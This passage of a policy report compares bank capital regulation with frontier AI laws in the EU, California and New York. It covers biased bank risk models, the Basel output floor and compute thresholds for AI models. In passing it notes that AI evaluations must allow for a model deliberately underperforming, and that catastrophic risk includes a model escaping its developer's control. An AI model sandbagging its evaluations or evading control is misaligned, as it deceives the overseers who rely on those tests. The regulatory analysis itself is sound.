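Much as the earlier evidence would suggest, banks stopped clustering below $50 billion, and about twice as many grew past it as before. Some began to cluster just below $100 billion instead and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Alvero and colleagues found that the estimated cost of crossing $50 billion almost disappeared, while the cost at $10 billion fell by about half.

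Supporters said the changes matched the rules more closely to the risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019) reports that opponents expected the benefits to go mainly to the banks and the added risks to fall on everyone else. Steele (2023) appeared in February, a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed. It called this kind of tailoring "fundamentally deregulatory" and argued that large banks should be able to withstand a wide range of dangers, including new ones.

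### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion in assets, which put it in the category with the lightest rules of the four. It took deposits mainly from technology firms and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 the bank disclosed losses on bonds it had sold, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed it.

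In April, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The first cause listed in Federal Reserve (2023) is that the bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did not do enough to make it fix the problems they found. Barr also blamed a change in supervisory policy and the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law for lowering standards and making supervision less effective.

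The lighter regime had reduced SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. According to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts the criticism of the managers and supervisors but not of the 2018 law. It blames inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases instead. The Fed had a stake in this question, since it had both raised rates and supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Higher rates help explain when the bank failed, but not why it was so exposed, because they reduced the value of long-term bonds at every bank that held them, and most of those banks survived.

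The complaint about supervisory policy is harder to assess. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the review's conclusions on this subject both its most interesting and most nebulous. Changes to capital requirements appear in published rules, but it is hard to show that an examiner hesitated to press a bank because senior officials wanted a lighter approach. If that did happen, restoring the old thresholds alone would not have fixed it.

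Stricter rules might also have missed some of the danger. Banks with under $700 billion in assets could leave losses on bonds classed as available for sale out of their regulatory capital. Ending that option would have revealed some of Silicon Valley Bank's losses earlier, but not those on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. More frequent stress tests would have helped only if they had included a sharp rise in interest rates.

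A rule can be worth having even if it only makes a bank failure less likely or less costly. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the Dodd–Frank rules that applied from $50 billion in assets would have cost a $200 billion bank about $3.5 million a year. Even if the true cost was ten times as high, a small reduction in the risk of a bank that size failing could have justified it. The case for relief is much stronger for a bank with $50 million in assets, because one more salary can eliminate its profit and its failure would do far less damage.

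## How banks and lending moved around capital rules

A bank that stays below $10 billion in assets to avoid a rule gives up growth. Regulatory arbitrage can be cheaper because it lets much the same lending continue under a lighter rule. Large banks have reduced their capital requirements by using their own estimates of how risky their loans are. Lending has also moved from banks to companies that bank capital rules don't cover, and from countries with strict rules to countries with lenient ones.

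### What a lower risk weight is worth

Basel II let banks use the regulator's risk weights (the standard approach) or, with a supervisor's permission, their own models. A bank that uses a model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

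Suppose a bank lends 100 million to companies without credit ratings, and its model gives these loans an average weight of 45%:

- Standard approach: 100 million × 100% × 8% = 8 million of capital
- Bank's own model: 100 million × 45% × 8% = 3.6 million of capital

Regulators had a good reason to allow this. Basel I gave every company loan the same risk weight, so, like a leverage ratio, it encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest. A model that distinguishes between safe and risky companies removes that incentive, provided that the bank estimates risk honestly.

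Small errors in the estimated probability of default change required capital most for safe borrowers, because the formula is steepest at low probabilities. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives the example of a German company with an estimated probability of 0.38%, the median in its data. The bank would need capital equal to 5.19% of an unsecured loan to this company. If the true probability were 0.54%, it would need 6.09%, about a sixth more.

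### German banks' estimates and actual defaults

Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 chose to use their own models. Each bank had to move its loans one portfolio at a time, usually over five years, under a plan it gave the supervisor. The supervisor examined each model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Once a portfolio had moved, the bank could not take individual loans out of it.

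During the transition, a bank's estimates determined the capital it needed for some loans but not for others, though it had to report estimates for both. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare estimates that saved the bank money with estimates that made no difference to it. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012.

| Average for loans by the 45 banks | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
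|---|---:|---:|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Estimates that affected capital were too low in all five years. The recession can't easily explain this, because the same banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. One bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's did not yet. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower. Differences in collateral can't explain the gap, because both banks were estimating the company's chance of default, not how much they would lose.

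The errors were largest where banks had most to gain. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated default risk, banks expected 0.06% of borrowers to default, but 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare also estimated a lower risk for the same company. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About 70% of the increase came from the loans that looked safest.

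None of this proves fraud. Banks underestimated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the first year after the reform than on loans made the year before it. They did not suddenly cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. A loan officer could produce this result by leaving a bad impression of a company's management out of the approved model's inputs, so that the model gave a lower estimate without anyone having altered it.

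The low risk estimates may also have been honest mistakes. The bank whose model gives a company the lowest estimate can offer it the best terms, so each bank tends to win the borrowers whose risk its own model underestimates. But banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, even to the same company, which suggests that they knew about at least some of the risk. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans. Supervisors did not see the interest rates.

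Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar pattern in syndicated loans. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, they compared the risk estimates of banks that shared the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and their estimates explained less of the loan's price. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that banks' estimates of the probability of default could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

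The two studies suggest different places for supervisors to look first. In Germany, the underestimates were largest for companies that appeared safe. Plosser and Santos found that a bank's capital affected its estimates most for large, risky and opaque loans. Low estimates save the most capital on safe borrowers, but they are probably hardest to challenge on opaque ones.

### Why small banks lost out

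A bank needs specialists, software and years of loan records to get a model approved. Much of this cost is fixed, so using models made sense mainly for large banks. The German banks that adopted them had average assets of €133 billion, 100 times the average for the rest. A small bank may have too few defaults to build a reliable model, however much it spends. Regulators had set the formula to require slightly less capital on average than the standard approach, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting models. The low estimates added to that advantage.

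Suppose a small bank and a large one compete to make the same 100 million in company loans, and the small bank needs 4.4 million more capital than the large one to do so. If each bank's owners expect a return eight percentage points above what the bank pays to borrow, the extra capital costs the small bank about 352,000 a year. The large bank could charge about 0.35 percentage points less interest and still give its owners the return they expect.

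After the reform, the 45 banks with models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. The increase was larger for companies with low estimated default risk, as regulators had intended, but banks also underestimated these companies' risk the most. The option to use models also affected small banks that never used it, by making their larger competitors' loans cheaper. A small bank that lost low-risk customers had a reason to replace them with riskier ones, since it needed the same capital for both.

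### What the 72.5% floor does

In 2017 the Basel Committee responded by setting stricter minimum values for some of banks' estimates and adding an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approaches would give. If the bank in the example had only its 100 million of company loans, the floor would work like this:

- Minimum risk-weighted assets: 100 million × 72.5% = 72.5 million
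- Capital needed: 72.5 million × 8% = 5.8 million

This would cut the large bank's advantage from 4.4 million to 2.2 million. Basel III's leverage ratio would not have reduced it, because 3% of 100 million is only 3 million.

But the floor applies to the bank's total, as Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?* explains, not to each group of loans. Suppose the bank has another 100 million of company loans for which it has no approved model, so they count at 100%:

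- Risk-weighted assets using the model where approved: 45 million + 100 million = 145 million
- Floor: (100 million + 100 million) × 72.5% = 145 million

The bank already meets the floor, so it needs no extra capital and can still hold only 3.6 million against the first group of loans. The floor mainly affects banks whose models produce low capital requirements for most of their business.

A separate floor for each group of loans would be stricter, but it would penalise a bank whose borrowers really were safe. Even the existing floor partly brings back the problem with Basel I, because once a bank is at the floor, the capital it needs for another company loan depends on the standard weight rather than its own estimate of the risk.

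The case for models is stronger than the German default figures alone suggest. Behn and colleagues found that the models that supervisors had approved were better than the others at telling which companies would default. Like the credit-scoring model in the earlier example, these models could help a bank choose its customers even though they predicted too few defaults.

### Where the floor stands

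The EU introduced its output floor at 50% in January 2025. The floor rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030, but some temporary relief lasts until the end of 2032. Walker (2025) reported in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that the full floor would increase banks' risk-weighted assets by an average of 8%.

Part of the relief is for loans to companies without credit ratings. When a bank calculates the floor, it can give such a company a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%. If all the borrowers in the example qualified, the floor would require about 3.8 million of capital instead of 5.8 million, hardly more than the 3.6 million from the model. The floor is supposed to limit the effect of banks' own estimates, but this relief depends on them, and in particular on low estimates, which were the least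 accurate in Germany.

The EU is considering whether to change the output floor. Of the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the temporary relief permanent would reduce capital requirements the most by 2033. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the push for relief.

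A senior French supervisor argues that reviews and repairs of banks' models have already dealt with the variation in their results (Alexander, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, 1 December 2026). The German study can't refute this, because its data end in 2012 and the European Central Bank began its main review of models in 2017. That review involved more than 200 on-site examinations, so the models may well have improved. But the German models had also passed an examination before banks could use them. Comparing the models' recent estimates with actual defaults would be better evidence than the fact that a review took place.

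The PRA published the UK's final rules in January 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). The floor reaches its full level in 2030. The PRA's reasons for the floor include fairer competition, and its *PS1/26* describes the floor as providing "a more consistent and level playing field".

In the US, the largest banks instead calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. In March 2026 regulators proposed a single calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). The proposal would end the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies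 propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Banks could still use models for market risk, without an output floor.

For ordinary loans, the American proposal is thus stricter about models than the Basel floor, since it doesn't use modelled figures at all. It isn't necessarily stricter about capital. Federal Reserve (2026) says the agencies' proposals would reduce capital requirements modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller ones.

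Smaller American banks could also choose to use the new calculation. Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026) notes that this might lower some banks' capital requirements but would be more complex. The banks would not need to build their own models, which was the largest obstacle for small German banks. In March, Mayer Brown expected the agencies to finish the rules later in the year (*US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). Bautzer and Wilkes reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the proposal gave no deadline for putting the rules into practice.

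### Lending by companies that are not banks

An output floor doesn't cover loans made by lenders other than banks. A mortgage company that takes no deposits doesn't have to meet bank capital requirements, so stricter rules for banks can give it an advantage. Economists often call such lenders shadow banks, though many are ordinary businesses that advertise to the public.

Shadow banks' share of new mortgages in the United States rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, according to *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017). Their share reached 75% among mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves borrowers with weaker credit.

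Banks faced new burdens after the financial crisis. Capital requirements rose, including those for the right to collect payments on other lenders' mortgages for a fee. Many banks had to settle lawsuits over their earlier lending. The government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and the OCC took over supervision of its banks.

These changes affected some banks much more than others, and each bank did more business in some counties than in others. Buchak and colleagues used these differences to separate the effects of regulation from those of a general change in the mortgage market. In counties where the local banks were more exposed to the new burdens, banks cut lending more and non-banks gained more market share.

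Technology also helped non-banks. Lenders that handled applications mainly online made about a quarter of non-bank mortgages in 2015. They charged 0.14–0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, so they probably attracted customers through convenience rather than price.

Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the market to estimate how much each cause contributed. They attributed about 60% of non-banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. The 60% covers lawsuits and stricter supervision as well as capital requirements, so it doesn't measure the effect of capital rules alone. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about why borrowers choose one lender over another.

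Non-banks passed on most of the risk they took by selling nearly all their mortgages, often with guarantees from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies. Losing this business could make a bank safer while taxpayers remained exposed to much of the same risk. The need to sell loans also limits how far non-banks can replace banks. A later paper, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), found that non-banks mainly replaced banks in loans that were easy to sell.

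Non-banks often keep the corporate loans they buy. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) covers syndicated term loans, which companies borrow as a fixed sum for a set period. Non-banks such as investment funds and insurers held about 20% of these loans by value in 1993 and 70% in 2014.

Irani and colleagues used a confidential US register that tracks who owns each share of a loan from year to year. They compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so a change in the borrower's prospects could not explain why one bank sold and another didn't. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell, especially troubled loans, which require more capital. Unexpected details in the US version of Basel III left some banks with less capital than planned, for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending, and these banks also sold more loans.

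A typical fall in banks' capital (one standard deviation) increased the non-bank share of a loan by 3.25 percentage points. That effect is clear but small compared with the 50-point rise in non-banks' share over two decades. Their share also grew especially fast between 2002 and 2006, well before Basel III. Capital rules pushed some loans out of banks, but other causes must explain much of the growth.

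The move to non-bank funding made some borrowers more vulnerable in a crisis. In 2008, loans with more non-bank funding were less likely to be renewed, and their prices fell further. The effects were stronger when the non-banks relied on funding that investors could withdraw quickly. Unlike a bank, such a lender has no insured deposits and may be unable to borrow from the central bank, so it may have to sell loans at a bad time. Irani and colleagues don't conclude that the move was harmful overall, since non-banks may also have made borrowing cheaper or spread risks better.

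### Lending across borders

A bank can also move its lending to a country with lighter rules. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, compared measures of how strictly countries regulated their banks with the flows of bank money between those countries. They found that banks moved money towards countries with lighter regulation.

The effect was significantly stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. A bank gains little from lax rules if it can't rely on the courts to recover its money, so capital is less likely to rush to whichever country has the weakest regulation. Measures of strictness also depend heavily on written rules, which can be misleading where authorities adopt rules without enforcing them, as in Angola.

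Lending can shift to banks outside a national rule without leaving the country. British regulators used to set different capital requirements for individual banks, but branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' capital rules. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that foreign branches lent more when British requirements increased. This offset about a third of the reduction in lending by the banks they covered, so most of the reduction remained.

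Governments may also weaken or delay a rule before any bank has moved, because they could lose business. MNI's *BOE* (2025) reports that the PRA postponed its Basel rules by a year to allow time for American plans to become clearer. Wilkes's *Europe’s next chore* (2026) reports that the American proposal has left the EU with difficult decisions about its own floor.

### Letting a firm design its own test

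German supervisors examined banks' risk models in advance and had banks validate them every year, but the risk estimates were still too low once capital requirements depended on them. Behn and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people are rewarded for scoring well on it. They doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks could still have changed their behaviour in response.

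The researchers found the bias by comparing banks' estimates with actual defaults and with other banks' estimates for the same borrower, so they didn't have to judge whether the models were well designed. They also had data on thousands of loans from many banks, whereas a supervisor examining one model at a time may not see enough defaults to tell bias from bad luck.

An AI developer that designs its own evaluations has a similar incentive if a bad result would delay a product, and its regulator would find it harder to check the results against events. About 2% of the German borrowers defaulted each year, so banks' estimates could be compared with actual defaults, but a regulator can't wait for a series of AI-assisted attacks to learn whether a developer's tests understated the risk. It is therefore more important that the same model is also tested by someone with nothing to gain from a good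 result. A regulator could also require some safeguards regardless of the developer's test results. Like the output floor, this would limit the damage from a biased test, but it would also burden developers whose tests were accurate.

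## Which firms the frontier-model laws cover in the EU, California and New York

California and New York let large AI developers design their own tests for catastrophic risk, as long as they publish their approach and follow it. The EU requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, and its regulator can also test those models. All three laws use training compute to help decide which models they cover. They cover few firms that only adapt or use a model, but in the EU a small firm can become responsible for a model it did not train.

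### The EU's two tiers

The EU's AI Act has put duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe such a model as one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The figure is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

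Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and show it to regulators on request. But the Act doesn't specify which tests providers in this lower tier must run.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm on a large scale. Its provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties begin with the main training run and last as long as the model does. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training starts.

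A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, so a small company whose model is just over 10²⁵ operations and well behind the leaders might escape the upper tier. But the company has to supply the evidence, and it must comply while it waits for an answer. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. A model below the threshold still belongs in the upper tier if it matches the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate models itself.

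The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so it is largest relative to turnover for small providers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

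### The Code of Practice

A provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires developers to consider four risks for each one: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

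Developers must evaluate their models for these risks with up-to-date methods, which may include benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. Evaluators need enough time, compute and access to find out what the model can really do, and they must account for the possibility that it deliberately underperforms. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

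The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, in proportion to their size, and they can ask the Commission's AI Office for help with evaluations. But they still have to evaluate any of their models that pose a systemic risk. Similarly, the British rules for small banks remove some of the work but keep the minimum capital ratio.

The Code is voluntary, as the US guidance on bank models was. A provider that doesn't sign it has to show compliance another way, and the European Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the Code's. It would therefore have to study the Code closely anyway. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, so a small provider might find signing cheaper.

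### What downstream developers are entitled to know

The medical software firm in the earlier example needs to know what its supplier's model can and can't do. Under the AI Act, the laboratory must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the uses the laboratory permits;
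- its architecture, number of parameters, licence, and release date;
- the kinds of input and output it handles, and the maximum length;
- the tools, instructions and infrastructure needed to build it into a product;
- the type and origin of the data used to train and test it, where applicable.

The list does not include evaluation results, although regulators can request them. Some results may be necessary to explain the model's limitations, so the laboratory can't always withhold them. But the software firm has no clear right to the full results and would probably have to negotiate for them. If the firm thinks the laboratory has broken the rules, it can complain to the AI Office.

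Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the model, its architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. They can't charge for access or forbid commercial use. A downstream developer can therefore inspect such a model more closely than a closed one, but has to do more of the work itself.

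### When a modified model counts as a new one

The Act does not specify how much a firm must change a model before becoming its provider. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the laboratory trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the software firm fine-tunes it (trains it further) on clinical letters with 10²² operations:

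- Threshold: 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵
- Share of the original compute: 10²² ÷ (5 × 10²⁵) = 0.02%

The firm would need about 1,700 times as much compute to reach the threshold, so it does not become the provider of the modified model. Even so, 10²² operations is a substantial job for a firm of this kind. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If the model has 100 billion parameters, 10²² operations would cover about 17 billion tokens, or roughly 25 million 500-word letters.

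The firm may not know how much compute the laboratory used, and laboratories often keep such figures secret. If it can't estimate the number, it can use a third of the 10²⁵ line as its threshold instead, because the original model is one with systemic risk. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still 330 times what the firm used but only a fifth of the real threshold for this model. A firm whose modification used an amount of compute between the two thresholds could therefore count as a provider only because the laboratory kept its figure secret.

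For a model without systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The same 10²² operations would be about 30% of that. A firm that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its own modification, such as documenting its changes and summarising the data it added. But if the original model poses a systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the upper-tier duties for the new model, including evaluation.

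The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small modifications should not be unduly burdened. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging firms from modifying small models, and it may change the rule as firms spend more compute on modifications.

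The guideline is much better at sparing small firms than at identifying risky changes. A downstream developer may need very little compute to remove a model's safeguards, even by accident. The Commission could in principle still treat such a firm as a provider, because its underlying test refers to a change in systemic risk and its guidelines allow case-by-case assessment. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But a firm that relied on the one-third figure would have good reason to be surprised if it were treated as a provider.

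It may be unclear who fine-tunes the model. If the software firm sends its letters to the laboratory, and the laboratory adjusts the model on its own computers, the laboratory still controls the parameters. The European Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

A firm can also become a provider without modifying a model. If an American laboratory clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and a small company sells an app there that uses it anyway, the Commission would treat the small company as the model's provider. The company could then have to evaluate a model it cannot properly examine. Most firms can avoid this by reading their licence, but a company that downloaded a model for free might not think to check.

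The software firm's duties for its finished product depend on the Act's separate rules for AI systems and for organisations that use high-risk ones.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act cover almost the same developers. Both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A frontier developer is one that has trained or begun to train such a model. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

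The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line for full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
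| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Main agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests its models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, how it responds to the results, and how it uses outside evaluators. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with certain weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

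When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

Neither law prescribes a particular test or clearly requires outside testing. A developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework, so a developer that promises demanding tests takes a greater legal risk than one that promises little. Publishing the frameworks may counteract the incentive to promise little, because customers and journalists can compare them. But they can't easily tell whether a developer has reported a weak test accurately.

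A frontier developer below the revenue line has much less to do. It must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. It does not need a framework or a summary of its tests. New York's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear how the state would punish a smaller one.

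The two states have no equivalent of the EU's one-third guideline. Suppose the laboratory had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the software firm added its 10²². The total would exceed the states' threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets the law as counting the original training and later modifications together, so the modified model might count as a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used" enough compute to train one, and the software firm has used only a tiny fraction of that amount. On the most natural reading, the firm is not covered. Even if it were, it would have only the lighter duties because its revenue is modest.

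New York's law originally measured size by compute spending instead. It covered companies whose total spending exceeded $100 million, provided that at least one frontier model had cost them over $5 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

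The change matters for new laboratories that have raised billions from investors but sell very little. One that spent $2 billion on compute and earned $50 million would have counted as large under the original law but would not under the current one.

New York also put its financial regulator in charge of the law. Large developers will have to register with a new office within the regulator and pay the office's costs. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties may grow without another vote in the legislature.

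### Frontier models below the compute line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that outside estimates had typically been too high. According to a post on the forum LessWrong the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

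These models are not frontier models under California's SB 53, and won't be under New York's law, even though some of them were among the most capable in the world. SB 53 therefore doesn't require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for them. California encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models that aren't frontier models, but doesn't require it.

Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million and Kaplan wrote of most models, not all. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the company's largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic would need a framework for those models but could legally leave the others out. Anthropic publishes safety reports well beyond this minimum, so the immediate effect may be small, but another developer with similarly efficient methods might publish only what the law requires.

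The EU's rules are much less likely to miss a model because it used too little computation. A model could use "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, as Anthropic said many of its models had, and still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The EU could also cover a model below 10²⁵ if its abilities matched those of the most advanced models, an alternative test that California and New York lack.

Until recently, researchers worried more that compute thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Fixed asset thresholds for banks have the same problem.

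Anthropic's disclosure shows that the opposite problem can exist at the same time. A compute threshold might cover many ordinary models from developers that use compute wastefully but miss an excellent model from an efficient developer. Raising the threshold to exclude the ordinary models would make it more likely to miss excellent ones.

### Why compute is hard to count

Training compute also omits much of what makes a recent model capable. Many models now perform better when they have more compute to work through a question or task, and training compute does not include this. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on compute used during a task changes which tasks AI agents can solve.

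Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini. In 2024 it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it was far smaller than the full o1 and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

They also point out that regulators could reasonably disagree on what to count. The EU includes the compute a developer uses to generate its own private training data, even for examples it later discards. California lists the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention generated data. Suppose a developer uses compute as follows:

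- Original training run: 6 × 10²⁵
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results: 3 × 10²⁵
- Generating private training data: 2 × 10²⁵

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if all three count, which puts the model above California's threshold. Leaving out the generated data lowers the total to 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. A developer could avoid the state's main duties by leaving that data out, much as banks gained from favourable estimates of their own risks.

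The EU's method has gaps too. When a developer passes a larger model's abilities on to a smaller one, a technique called distillation, the method doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore learn from one trained with 10²⁶ operations and still fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers may also use estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ might be above the threshold.

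Compute nevertheless has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter, to find models that regulators should examine more closely. The results of that examination, not the compute figure, would then determine the safeguards. A low threshold does limited harm in such a scheme, because a quick check can clear an ordinary model. The EU's procedure for contesting the presumption comes close to this, though the provider has to do the work. A high threshold is more dangerous, because nobody has to check the models below it.

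Developers are also discussing other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories limit themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects gains in efficiency that compute does not, but Kaplan points out that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. A threshold based on loss would therefore miss some of the same improvements as one based on compute.

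### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose that frontier laws cover companies rather than particular models. A law might cover a company once its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier models, so a regulator could concentrate on those few.

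Such a law would solve the problem that Anthropic's figures show. A covered company's duties could extend to all its powerful models, including those below 10²⁶ operations. They could also cover dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of a new training method. SB 53 partly takes this approach, because its revenue threshold applies to the company. But a company must also cross the compute threshold, and most of the duties apply only to models above it.

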